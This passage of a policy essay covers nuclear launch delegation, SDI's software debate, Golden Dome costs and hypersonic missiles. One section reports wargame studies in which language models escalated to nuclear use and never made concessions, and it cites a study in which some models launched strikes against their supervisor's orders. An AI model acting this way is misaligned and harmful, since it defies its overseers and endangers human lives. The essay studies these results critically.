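Presidents gave some commanders more authority while also making the weapons harder to use without permission. A permissive action link is a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from being armed until someone enters the right code. It can stop soldiers who disobey their standing orders, as well as anyone who seizes the weapon.

The lock program started with American weapons assigned to NATO, many of them at bases in allied countries. The President and the Bomb's *Document Library* lists a memorandum on these locks from June 1962 and another from March 1963 that gave the project the highest national priority. By August 1963 officials were considering a lock for Minuteman missiles, and in 1964 they discussed locks for several other weapons.

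A government can combine locks with predelegation by giving the codes to a few senior commanders, who then have the authority and the means to fire, while the crews under them have neither. Who holds the codes therefore matters as much as whether a weapon has a lock. This arrangement would suit Eisenhower's wish to trust his top commanders without letting them pass the authority down.

The 1968 change in the standing orders also reduced the danger of delegation without ending it. By then the Soviet Union could retaliate on a large scale, which made an automatic all-out response look suicidal. Greater vulnerability had led Eisenhower to delegate launch authority more widely, but it later gave Johnson's advisers a reason to restrict how commanders could use that authority.

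### Automated threats and simulated crises

A rival may suspect that a leader who threatens nuclear war is bluffing and will back down. An automatic system could make the threat more believable because nobody would have to decide at the last moment to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz tested people's reactions to such threats in survey experiments in 2025. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes their finding as evidence that automated nuclear threats may be more credible because they reduce human control.

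If so, leaders have a reason to automate that the inequality leaves out. But an automated threat works only if the rival knows about it, whereas Eisenhower's instructions were secret. Survey respondents also don't face the pressure of a real crisis, and a threat they find believable might still provoke a rival instead of deterring it.

Payne had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both players acted at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the game occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one to simulate an accident.

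| Model | Games with tactical nuclear use | Games reaching all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so in one game. GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times when the accident rule escalated a choice that was already extreme. The models sometimes became less aggressive, but none chose any of the eight options that involved giving something up, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender.

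GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a time limit and in all of its games with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. This suggests that a model that looks restrained in one test may behave very differently when it is about to lose and has few turns left. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the time limit may not explain the whole change.

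Earlier experiments also found escalation. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2024 study in which all five models tested escalated simulated conflicts, and a 2025 study of twelve models, some of which launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. Payne cites another study in which models were more aggressive than human national security experts facing the same crisis between the United States and China.

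None of these experiments shows how often an AI system would use real weapons. A language model playing a leader in a game has a reason to win but no people whose lives are at risk, and Payne's sample of 21 games is small. His games also measured how models escalate against an opponent, while Petrov had to decide whether an attack was happening. But the results are evidence against assuming that a model would be cautious by default, and a government would want to be sure of that caution before delegating a launch decision to it.

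### Promises to keep humans in control

On November 16, 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, note that the United States, Britain and France had already made a similar commitment together. The Arms Control Association's *Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, lists statements by seven nuclear-armed states:

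| State | Recent position |
|---|---|
| United States | A human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's nuclear decisions (May 2026) |
| Russia | Human involvement and judgment play a decisive role (2026) |
| China | All relevant weapon systems under human control (November 2025) |
| United Kingdom | Human political control of nuclear weapons at all times (2022) |
| France | Human control of all actions critical to nuclear decisions (2022, noted again in 2026) |
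| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons remain under human control (February 2026) |
| Pakistan | Supports human control and urges all nuclear-armed states to endorse it |

The list includes no statement from Israel or North Korea. The United States has kept its position through a change of president, and Congress has put a version of it into law. Section 1638 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 makes it US policy that AI should not compromise the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's nuclear decisions.

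The United Nations has discussed the subject less precisely. General Assembly Resolution 79/239 concerns AI in the military domain as a whole, and governments sent comments in response. Pakistan supported human control over the use of nuclear weapons. Russia called human control of weapons that use AI an important constraint, but opposed putting the phrase "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not clearly define it.

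Russia's objection is self-serving but points to a real problem. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, observes that each country has its own understanding of human control. One may require a person to approve each action, while another may require only that a person be able to intervene. The commitments also differ in scope, since the American wording covers informing the president and carrying out an order, while the Biden–Xi statement mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

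Even the strictest of these promises would not have prevented the main dangers of the Cold War. Eisenhower's commanders and the officers who would have carried out the 1968 plan against two countries were all human. A president who launched missiles because of a false warning would still have been a human in control. The Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "woefully insufficient."

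As of July 2026 the major nuclear powers had no agreed limits on AI in nuclear operations and were not holding talks on how to enforce human control. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian warheads, had expired in February. In October Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubted that every nuclear power would keep its promise of human control, citing the dead hand as a precedent in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They think automated launch decisions might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground, which also have the most reason to fear a first strike.

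## Missile shields and the demand for automatic decisions

Leaders considered launching on warning because they could not stop a missile in flight. On March 23, 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to stop one. His speech, reprinted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archive* (2023), described a future in which technology would make ballistic missiles "impotent and obsolete." The speech led to a research program called the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called Star Wars.

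A country that could block every enemy missile could also attack without fearing retaliation, so a working shield would have given the United States a decisive advantage. According to Time's *Upsetting a Delicate Balance*, written just before arms talks in 1985, Soviet leaders thought a shield would neutralize their retaliatory forces and tempt the United States to strike first.

### From a private group to a national program

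A private group called High Frontier, led by the retired general Daniel Graham, promoted the idea before the government did. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *They Called It Star Wars* reports that the group made two presentations to Reagan and that Graham published his plan through the Heritage Foundation in March 1982. George Keyworth, the White House science adviser, was a protégé of Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped invent the hydrogen bomb and strongly favored missile defense. Keyworth asked a panel of scientists to assess the possibilities, and the panel's recommendations were lukewarm. Few senior officials knew of the new policy until just before Reagan announced it.

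The Pentagon did its detailed study of how to build a shield after the speech. An official summary in the Reagan Library acknowledged "significant technical challenges and uncertainties" but expressed confidence in the ingenuity of American scientists and engineers. It also promised less than Reagan had. The program would give future presidents an option to strengthen deterrence with a mix of offensive and defensive forces, so the United States would keep its own nuclear missiles.

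### Four chances to stop a missile

The planned defense had several layers, each aimed at a different part of a missile's flight.

| Phase | What happens | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Boost | Engines push the missile into space | 3 to 5 minutes |
| Post-boost | A small carrier releases warheads and decoys | a few minutes |
| Midcourse | Warheads and decoys coast through space | 20 minutes |
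| Terminal | Warheads fall through the atmosphere | about a minute |

Layers are attractive because their effects multiply. Suppose an enemy fires 1,000 missiles with ten warheads each, and each of four layers stops 80 percent of what reaches it:

10,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 16 warheads

If the boost layer fails completely and the others work as planned, 80 warheads get through. The real result would probably be worse, because the midcourse layer would face five times as many warheads as its designers had expected, along with all the decoys. The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently, which they might not if they shared software.

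The boost phase is the best time to shoot down a missile, because the missile is climbing slowly, its flame is easy to see from space, and one hit destroys all of its warheads and decoys. A defense of missile silos could do without a boost layer, since the owner can tolerate losing some silos, but a defense of cities has to stop nearly every warhead. Reagan's goal of defending cities therefore made designers depend on the boost phase, which left the least time for a human decision.

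### The boost-phase arithmetic

The Christian Science Monitor's *People in the 'star wars' cockpit*, published in 1988, gives the Pentagon's planning figures. The boost phase lasted five minutes at most. American sensors would need about 30 seconds to register a launch, and interceptor rockets based in space would need at least two minutes to reach their targets. The time left to decide is:

300 − 30 − 120 = 150 seconds

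Only the closest interceptors could arrive in two minutes, and the defense needed time to aim and fire at many missiles. The program's schedule therefore had interceptors leaving 58 seconds after the enemy launch, which would have given the commander 28 seconds to decide. But James Abrahamson, the Air Force general who ran the program, told a senator that a decision 40 to 100 seconds after launch would do little harm to performance, which implies that the commander would have had 10 to 70 seconds.

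The Soviet Union could have shortened this further by building missiles whose engines burned faster. The American MX burned for about three minutes, and engineers in the 1980s thought that a missile could finish its boost phase in about one. A laser reaches its target almost instantly, so it would leave more time than a rocket:

| Boost phase | Seconds left to decide, with interceptors | Seconds left to decide and fire, with lasers |
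|---|---|---|
| 300 seconds | 150 | 270 |
| 180 seconds | 30 | 150 |
| 100 seconds | none (50 too few) | 70 |
| 60 seconds | none (90 too few) | 30 |

A laser still has to destroy its targets one after another. If the Soviet Union had launched all of its roughly 1,400 intercontinental missiles at once, and a commander had taken 30 seconds to decide, the lasers would have had 240 seconds to hit them:

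1,400 ÷ 240 = about 6 missiles a second

Against missiles that burned for 60 seconds, the lasers would have had to hit 47 a second even if the commander acted instantly. Nobody can choose targets at either rate. A battle-management report commissioned by the program said that in an early system people would make some of the decisions about which weapon should fire at which target, and that computers would take these over later.

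Keeping a person in the decision also makes a shield more expensive. In a given time, an interceptor in orbit can reach any target within a certain radius. If the flight time falls by half, the radius does too, and the area it covers falls to a quarter. To a first approximation:

interceptors needed ∝ 1 / (flight time)²

Suppose an interceptor has 120 seconds to reach its target, and a commander spends 30 of them deciding whether to fire. The defense then needs (120 ÷ 90)², or about 1.8, times as many interceptors. A government can avoid buying the extra interceptors by letting the computer fire immediately.

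### Who would decide to fire?

In April 1984 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned Keyworth, Abrahamson and Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. According to the Los Angeles Times, Senator Paul Tsongas asked who would decide to fire, and Cooper said that by the 1990s it might be a computer. Tsongas joked about running the robot R2-D2 for president. He also asked whether anyone had told Reagan that he was out of the decision, and Keyworth said he had not. When Senator Joseph Biden suggested that a president might make a mistake, Cooper answered that technology might prevent it.

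Cooper had a reason to promote computers. DARPA had just begun Strategic Computing, a large research program on machine intelligence, and Roland and Shiman (2002) call their chapter about him in *Strategic Computing* "Robert Cooper: Salesman." Nobody had yet designed the controls, so the exchange is better evidence of what an enthusiastic official was willing to say than of any settled plan. Four years later, the manager of missile-defense programs at Ford Aerospace told The Christian Science Monitor that "virtually no work" had gone into how people would control the system.

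Section 224 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Years 1988 and 1989* (1987) forbids federal agencies to plan or pay for a boost-phase or post-boost defense that could open fire "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority." Congressional aides called it the "people that launch" amendment. Abrahamson said the amendment fitted the Pentagon's plans because "man will make the final engagement decision."

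The law does not say that the person must be the president, or that someone must approve each shot. According to The Christian Science Monitor, officials thought that in a tense period the president might give the system's military commander the authority to start the defense. They also said an attack would rarely come as a complete surprise, since political tension or troop movements would probably give days or weeks of notice. A commander could use that time to prepare, but if he switched the shield on in advance, he would choose only the period in which it could fire, and the software would decide whether a particular flame was a missile. High Frontier had gone further in 1982 and proposed firing interceptors before the Soviet missiles left the ground, which would have given people more time to decide but required them to do so without the evidence of a launch.

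Automation is easier to defend for missile shields than for nuclear retaliation. If a shield fired at a false alarm, it might waste interceptors or destroy a rocket carrying a satellite. That would be serious, especially if Moscow mistook it for the start of a war, but far less serious than launching nuclear missiles at a country that had not attacked. In the inequality for delegation, the loss from a mistake is smaller, so a government could reasonably accept a higher risk of one.

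The United States never built the system, so no authority moved to a machine, but the plans show how the demand for automatic decisions arose. Belief in a complete shield led engineers to focus on intercepting missiles in the boost phase, which was so short that they turned to computers to make the decisions.

### Parnas and the software

In June 1985 the software engineer David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the program on computing. He had worked for the military for years and did not object to defense research in general. He explained his reasons in eight short essays, which American Scientist published that fall.

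Parnas began by arguing that a few tests tell engineers less about software than about most other things they build. A bridge that holds ten tons and twenty tons will hold fifteen, but a program can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one between them because of a single wrong instruction. Large programs also have far too many possible states for anyone to test them all. Programmers make such software reliable by putting it into use and correcting the errors they find, often for years.

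A missile defense could not go through that process. Its programmers would not know exactly what Soviet warheads and decoys looked like until the attack. The computers would have to work together while the enemy was destroying some of them. The battle would be over in about an hour, too soon for anyone to find and fix an error. Only a nuclear war could test the system realistically.

He then considered remedies including better programming methods, artificial intelligence and mathematical proofs of correctness, and concluded that none would be enough. Alan Borning (1987), a computer scientist at the University of Washington, explains that a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, a formal description of what it should do. The specification itself may still leave something out. In 1960 an American warning system raised a false alarm when the moon rose, and a proof would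 not have prevented this if nobody had thought to include the moon. Borning cites an official estimate that the shield would need 6 to 10 million lines of code. It would also have to act within about 90 seconds of detecting a launch, and programmers would have to keep updating it as Soviet weapons changed.

Parnas finally argues that even if the software were perfect, nobody could know that before a war. The United States would therefore keep its nuclear missiles in case the shield failed, and the Soviet Union would build more in case it worked. Reagan's goal of making the missiles obsolete would be out of reach whether or not the software worked. This argument is stronger than a prediction that the software would fail, because it requires only reasonable doubt that the software would work.

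### The replies to Parnas

John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, disagreed. In a draft in the SAILDART (1985) archive, he pointed out that a huge AT&T program had worked when the company switched it on, though it had never been tested in "battle." He thought programmers could prove parts of the code correct and simulate attacks more complex and stressful than a real one. In notes for another draft, also in SAILDART (1985), he added that the Soviet devices for getting through the shield would also depend on programs that were hard to debug, and that "perfection is not required in order to have a deterrent effect."

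The Heritage Foundation's *Meeting the Challenge of SDI Battle Management* also relied on simulation. It argued that a computer cannot tell a simulated attack from a real one, so a realistic simulation tests it properly. That is true, but it does not answer Parnas's objection. A simulation contains only the surprises its designers have thought of, and the Soviet Union had every reason to devise others.

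The panel that Parnas left became known as the Eastport Group and delivered *Summer Study 1985* (1985) to the program's director that December. The panel included computer scientists from Princeton, Caltech and Berkeley. They agreed with Parnas that the centralized designs then under discussion required too much of software, and they criticized contractors for designing the weapons before the software. But they thought the Pentagon could solve the problem by dividing the defense into small groups of sensors and weapons that mostly worked on their own. Engineers could test one group and draw conclusions about the rest, and one group's failure would not disable the others.

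This was the best of the replies, because it changed the design to suit what programmers could do. Parnas answered that the groups would still need to exchange data about targets, so they would not be truly independent. Identical software could also fail in every group at the same moment. AT&T's network failed in a similar way in January 1990, when a fault spread from one switching center to another and blocked long-distance calls for about nine hours. Each of the 114 centers had its own computer, but they all ran software with the same programming error.

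The experts remained divided, sometimes within one department. A member of the Eastport Group taught in Berkeley's computer science division, where a colleague circulated a petition calling the program "technically dubious and politically unwise" (*Statement on Star Wars, UC Berkeley CS Division, 1985*). Herbert Lin, who would study military optimism four decades later, warned in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense* (1985) that reliable software for the shield might be impossible to develop.

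Much of the disagreement came from the two sides' different standards. McCarthy was right that an unreliable shield could still deter an attack, because a Soviet general could not count on its failing. But Parnas was also right that nobody could trust such a shield enough to give up nuclear weapons. The defenders showed that the software might be good enough for the purpose in the official summary, which was more modest than the one Reagan had described on television.

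### The X-ray laser

Teller's laboratory in Livermore, California, was working on an especially ambitious weapon, a nuclear bomb that would explode in space. In the instant before the blast destroyed them, thin rods around the bomb would turn some of its energy into X-ray beams. Each rod could point at a different missile.

In December 1983 Teller wrote to Keyworth that work on the laser was ready to move from science to engineering. Roy Woodruff, who directed Livermore's weapons program, thought this was badly wrong and drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it. A year later Teller told another official that a single laser the size of a desk might be able to destroy the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Woodruff resigned his post in 1985. Other scientists found that the instruments in some underground tests had made the beam look brighter than it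 was, and the laser never became a weapon.

It would also have required an extremely fast decision. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons from orbit, so supporters suggested keeping the lasers on submarines and launching them when an attack began. A person or a machine would then have had to send a nuclear bomb into space within seconds of a warning. The system was supposed to free the world from nuclear missiles, but it would have carried the risks of launch on warning and left even less time to check whether the warning was real.

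In *SDI Seen Spurring Warhead Growth*, a 1980s newspaper report now in the Reagan Library, Woodruff's successor George Miller and another laboratory official also complained that the Pentagon might be endangering important research by setting an unrealistic timetable. Another criticism in the report was that some expensive experiments seemed designed to win public and congressional support rather than produce knowledge. The officials' laboratory received money from the program, so they had little reason to invent faults in it.

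### Two outside reviews

The American Physical Society, the main professional body of American physicists, published a study of lasers and particle beams in 1987. The study group, which had access to secret research, estimated that every candidate weapon needed at least a hundredfold improvement in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider using it against missiles. Scientists would need ten years or more of intensive research just to learn whether such weapons could be effective and survive an attack. They still had to confirm much of the basic physics behind the X-ray laser.

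In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science, examined the rest of the system. It judged that there was a significant probability that the software would fail catastrophically the first time the shield was used in a real war, which supported Parnas. It also thought that space-based interceptors could destroy some Soviet missiles in the late 1990s, but that the number would depend heavily on how quickly the Soviet Union introduced faster-burning missiles.

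Neither review said that missile defense was impossible. The physicists did not examine interceptor rockets, which became the center of the program partly because the lasers were so far from ready. Rockets were more practical than lasers but leave less time to decide, so they made human control harder.

### Thirty billion dollars and no shield

The Department of Defense's *1990 Report to Congress on the Strategic Defense Initiative* described Brilliant Pebbles as one of the program's biggest breakthroughs. These were small interceptors that would orbit separately, each with its own sensors and computer. They resembled the loosely connected defense that the Eastport Group had recommended. Once a commander had switched them on, they could have found and attacked missiles without further orders, which would make them autonomous weapons by the Pentagon's current definition.

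The department expected the president to be able to make an informed decision about deployment within three years. Congress was less patient. According to Time, it had by then appropriated $20.2 billion in seven years, and the House cut the next year's budget to $3 billion, almost $2 billion below the request. In September 1992 Cooper (1992), in *Congressional Misperceptions and the SDI Battle of the Budget*, warned that with the cuts some senators wanted, the program could not even aim for deployment around 2002. (This was Henry Cooper, the program's director, who was no relation to the DARPA official's job or agency.)

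The Clinton administration ended the Strategic Defense Initiative under that name in 1993, after spending of about $30 billion had failed to put any part of the shield into service. Cooper and Abrahamson wrote an article that year defending what the money had achieved. Their defense had some merit, because research on interceptors that destroy a warhead by colliding with it contributed to later systems. In 2004 the United States began installing such interceptors in Alaska and California, and it now has 44. They are meant to stop a small attack, mainly from North Korea, and they strike warheads in midcourse, when there are minutes to decide.

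### Did SDI help to end the Cold War?

Supporters often credit the program with convincing the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev that his country could not afford to compete, and so pushing him toward reform and disarmament. Gorbachev certainly took it seriously. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he and Reagan came close to agreeing on enormous cuts in nuclear weapons, but the deal collapsed because Gorbachev wanted to confine work on the shield to the laboratory and Reagan refused.

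Pavel Podvig has studied the Soviet response to Reagan's proposed missile shield through the papers of Vitaly Katayev, a Communist Party official who dealt with arms policy. He found that the Soviet defense industry answered with large packages of projects, many of which designers had wanted before Reagan's speech. Like program managers in Washington, they used a foreign threat to get money. Soviet experts also came to believe that countermeasures costing far less than a shield could defeat it.

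In Podvig's account, the program did more to delay agreement than to encourage it. The Soviet Union made progress in arms control after it stopped demanding limits on the American program as a condition of any agreement. In early 1987 Gorbachev agreed to negotiate separately on intermediate-range missiles, and that December the two countries signed a treaty to eliminate them.

These records are better evidence than the memories of American officials, but they cannot establish what Gorbachev thought privately. He might have worried about falling behind in computers and electronics even if his experts said they could overcome the shield. The claim that the program bankrupted the Soviet Union is much less plausible, because the documents do not show a crash effort to build a matching shield.

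### Golden Dome

President Donald Trump revived the idea of a national missile shield with an executive order on January 27, 2025. The shield, which he called Golden Dome, would include interceptors in space to hit missiles during their boost phase. That May he said it would cost $175 billion and be ready in about three years. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* uses this plan to illustrate the planning fallacy.

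Within a year the official estimate had changed. The Fiscal Times' *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Could Cost $1.2 Trillion* (2026) reports that the program's director expected to spend $185 billion over ten years. The White House had asked for $15 billion a year for the next five years, and Congress had approved about $24 billion. The request and the approved money total about $99 billion, a little more than half the director's figure.

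The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes independent estimates for Congress, gave a much higher estimate in May 2026. SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* reports that the CBO put the cost of developing, building and running a national shield for 20 years at $1.191 trillion, about twice its estimate from the year before. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) adds that the shield would still probably fail to stop an all-out attack.

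The two totals are not directly comparable because the director's covers deploying the system over ten years, while the CBO's covers 20 years and includes operating it. The CBO had no detailed plan to work from, so it estimated the cost of the abilities listed in Trump's order. PBS's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' estimated to cost $1.2 trillion* (2026) quotes the CBO's description of its estimate as "one illustrative approach." The real program could cost much less if its abilities are much more limited.

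Most of the difference comes from the boost phase. In The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*, the space-based interceptors account for more than 60 percent of the CBO's total, or at least $715 billion. There would be 7,800 of them, yet they could engage only ten missiles at once, because nearly all of them would be over the wrong part of the earth when an attack began:

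$715 billion ÷ 10 = about $72 billion per missile

An enemy could overwhelm that layer by launching an eleventh missile at the same time, and that missile would cost a tiny fraction of $72 billion. In 1985 Reagan's adviser Paul Nitze argued that a shield would be worth deploying only if adding to it cost less than adding missiles to defeat it. The space layer in the CBO's estimate fails that test by a wide margin.

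Physicists had reached similar conclusions before Trump's announcement. In early 2025 a panel of the American Physical Society estimated that the United States would need about 16,000 space-based interceptors to try to stop ten of North Korea's solid-fuel missiles fired in quick succession. That is about twice the CBO's number. Such estimates vary with how fast the interceptors fly and how long the enemy's engines burn, but both numbers are far below what Russia's or China's arsenal would require.

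The inverse-square rule gives a rough estimate of what it would cost to leave time for human judgment. If the CBO's interceptors had 120 seconds to reach a target, reserving 30 of them for a decision would raise the number needed from 7,800 to about 13,900. At the same cost per interceptor, those 30 seconds would add more than $500 billion. The 120 seconds is an assumption borrowed from the 1980s, so the exact figure means little, but any official trying to keep the price down will feel pressure to shorten the time for a decision.

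The program initially aims for much less than a complete shield. Its first phase concentrates on deterring a limited strike by a rogue state and an attack meant to kill American leaders, according to Aviation Week's *Key Focus For First Golden Dome Rollout* (2026). If a modest defense of Washington made the president more likely to survive, it could weaken the case for the kind of predelegation Eisenhower approved, even as it gave computers more control over interceptors.

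Funding for Golden Dome remains uncertain. In August 2026 the general in charge warned that "there is no Golden Dome" unless Congress makes it a priority (Novelly 2026, *'There is no Golden Dome' unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns*). But the program may be hard to stop. Congressional negotiators wrote a "next-generation missile defense shield" into national policy in the defense bill for fiscal 2026, and Payload's *NDAA on Golden Dome, Acquisition, Nat Sec Launch* explains that a future president would need Congress to undo it.

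Lieutenant General Brian Gibson told DefenseScoop that the first large tests, also in 2026, were meant to check the software and new links between sensors and the weapons that fire on their data. This is an improvement on the 1980s, when contractors often left such work until last. However, a successful test of the links does not answer Parnas's point about an enemy's surprises. Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* (2026) reports that senior military leaders see a key role for AI in the command system. That role could be sorting sensor data for an officer, or assigning interceptors and firing them.

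Some advocates of tighter rules on military AI would exempt missile defense. *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, April 2026) proposed a law giving people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, with an exception for "time-critical defensive systems." The exception is sensible for a ship under missile attack, but it could also cover a national missile shield.

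The 1987 law is stricter for the boost and post-boost phases, and a government compilation from February 2025 still lists it. The law would cover Golden Dome's space-based interceptors during those phases, but not interceptors that strike in midcourse or later.

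## Hypersonic missiles and the argument from speed

The American interceptors in Alaska and California can destroy warheads only in space, so a weapon that stayed in the atmosphere could fly under them. In 2018 President Putin announced that Russia was developing one, a glider called Avangard, and said it was "absolutely invulnerable." Scientific American's *The Physics and Hype of Hypersonic Weapons* links his announcement to the missile defenses that the United States built after 2002, when it left the treaty that had restricted them.

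Americans made similar claims about the new missiles. Cameron Tracy, in *Technological Surprise and Normalization Through Use* (2026), quotes General Mark Milley, who chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying, "There is no defense against hypersonic." Others wrote that a country under attack would have too little time to identify the missiles, let alone choose a response, and some analysts concluded that a machine might have to choose the response instead.

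### Gliders, cruise missiles and ballistic missiles

The new hypersonic missiles are set apart from ballistic missiles by their flight path, not their speed. The hypersonic threshold, Mach 5, is about 1.5 kilometers a second. Ballistic missiles with a range of more than a few hundred kilometers also fly this fast, and intercontinental ones exceed Mach 20.

A rocket carries a hypersonic glider above the atmosphere, as it would a ballistic warhead. The glider then dives back into the atmosphere, pulls up, and glides the rest of the way at an altitude of roughly 30 to 50 kilometers, held up by lift like an airplane. A hypersonic cruise missile stays in the atmosphere and has an engine that burns fuel with oxygen from the air. It is usually slower than the fastest gliders.

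Both can turn for much of their flight, while an ordinary ballistic warhead follows a predictable arc. But turning at these speeds is slow and reduces range. In an example from Scientific American, a glider at Mach 15 takes about seven minutes to change direction by 30 degrees and loses 450 of the 3,000 kilometers it could otherwise have flown. Engineers can also fit a ballistic warhead with fins or flaps that let it maneuver in its last few minutes, a technology that dates from the 1960s.

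The glider is an old idea too. German engineers designed one in the late 1930s, but their government judged ballistic missiles cheaper and more effective. The United States spent $5.5 billion, in 2021 dollars, on a glider called Dyna-Soar and abandoned it in 1963 because the Pentagon could not find a mission for it. Interest revived after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when officials wanted to hit distant terrorists with conventional warheads. They thought other countries would be less likely to mistake a glider's unusual path for a nuclear attack.

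The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Slowing the Hypersonic Arms Race* (2021) adds that the United States kept these weapons out of the New START treaty because it expected to deploy them first. Russia put Avangard into service in 2019 and China deployed the DF-17 in 2020, before any American glider was ready, which makes the American decision a clear example of the fallacy of the last move.

### Flight times over 8,100 kilometers

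In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles*, Tracy and Wright (2021) compared a glider with a ballistic missile launched on the same kind of rocket. One target was 8,100 kilometers away, about the distance from Chicago to Moscow. The glider starts to glide 10.1 minutes after launch, at 6.1 kilometers a second and with 5,000 kilometers left. Air resistance then slows it continuously. The glide takes about 16 minutes according to a formula Tracy and Wright published in 2023, so the whole flight takes about 26 minutes.

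A ballistic missile can take a high arc, which uses the least energy, or a lower and shorter path called a depressed trajectory. The glider was moving at 7.1 kilometers a second before it pulled up. If a warhead on the lower path kept that speed for the last 5,000 kilometers, its flight would take:

10.1 + 5,000 ÷ (7.1 × 60) = about 22 minutes

| Weapon | Time to fly 8,100 kilometers |
|---|---|
| Ballistic missile, low path | about 22 minutes |
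| Hypersonic glider | about 26 minutes |
| Ballistic missile, high arc | about 30 minutes |
| Subsonic cruise missile, if one could fly that far | at least 7.5 hours |

The ballistic times are rough estimates, but their order matches what Tracy and Wright found. Gliders look revolutionary only when compared with subsonic cruise missiles. A glider beats a ballistic missile on the usual high arc by a few minutes, and a country could already save those minutes by flying a ballistic missile on a lower path.

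Ballistic missiles also arrive sooner than gliders at shorter distances. Wright and Tracy, in *Hypersonic Weapons*, calculated that a glider takes about 20 percent longer than a maneuvering ballistic warhead over 1,000 kilometers, and 30 percent longer over 2,000 to 3,000. Those figures are for a glider that has slowed to Mach 5 before its final dive. One still flying at Mach 9 at that point arrives only about half a minute later than the warhead over 3,000 kilometers, but it needs a heavier rocket.

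Pentagon officials disputed this work, saying that classified data showed better performance. Breaking Defense (2021) pointed out that a glider's maneuvers make it harder to track and shoot down than a ballistic missile. Secret tests may well have produced gliders that lose less speed than the one in the model, which used data from American flights in 2010 and 2011. But any glider meets air resistance that a warhead in space avoids. In *Quantification of Hypersonic Missile Capabilities using the Hypersonic Glide Vehicle Simulator*, Tracy, Wright and colleagues (2026) still conclude that gliders are slower on average and more expensive than comparable ballistic missiles, though their maneuverability could be useful on some missions.

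### What the United States is buying

In 2020 Congress provided $3.2 billion for hypersonic weapons and defenses against them, about 3 percent of the Pentagon's research and development budget. By then the military had given up on intercontinental gliders, partly because tests had gone badly, and was working on conventionally armed missiles with ranges of up to a few thousand kilometers. The Army and Navy chose to share a cone-shaped glider derived from a maneuvering warhead of the 1970s. The Air Force preferred a wedge-shaped design, but after several failed tests it announced in early 2023 that it did not plan to buy the glider.

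The case for hypersonic missiles is narrower than the word "revolutionary" suggests. Sayler, in *Hypersonic Weapons*, cites General John Hyten, a former head of US Strategic Command, who wanted them for distant, well-defended or fleeting targets such as missiles on trucks. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* compared them with cheaper options. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Faces Wins, Losses With Hypersonic Weapons*, the office reasoned that much cheaper cruise missiles would be enough if time did not matter. If it did, ballistic missiles with maneuvering warheads would be enough unless the enemy could intercept them in midcourse. Hypersonic missiles could cost a third more than those ballistic missiles, so they are worth the extra money only against urgent targets protected by midcourse defenses.

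### The Kinzhal and the Tsirkon in Ukraine

In March 2022 Russia fired Kinzhal missiles from aircraft at two Ukrainian supply depots, the first use in war of a weapon that its owner called hypersonic. Ordinary missiles could have hit the same targets. President Biden said the Kinzhal carried the same warhead as any other missile and made little difference, except that it was "almost impossible to stop."

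Ukraine shot down a Kinzhal on May 4, 2023, with an American-made Patriot system, and stopped a volley of six on May 16. These early interceptions used a type of interceptor first deployed in the late 1990s. According to Tracy, about a quarter of Ukraine's attempts to intercept Kinzhals have succeeded. Russia apparently first used the Tsirkon, a hypersonic cruise missile, in February 2024. By the end of that year, Ukraine had reportedly intercepted slightly more than a third of the Tsirkons fired.

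These rates are not directly comparable, because the first covers only the Kinzhals that Ukraine tried to intercept, while the second covers all the Tsirkons that Russia fired. Both contradict Milley's claim that no defense was possible, but they also mean that the missiles usually got through.

Wright and Tracy's work helps to explain both results. To hit a dodging target reliably, an interceptor must be able to turn two to three times as sharply as the target, and the force available for turning grows with the square of speed. They calculate that the newest Patriot interceptor, which flies at about Mach 6, can reliably hit a glider flying no faster than that. Thick air slows every missile as it dives, so many become slow enough to hit. But a glider that began its dive at Mach 10 or more would stay too fast for most of the way down.

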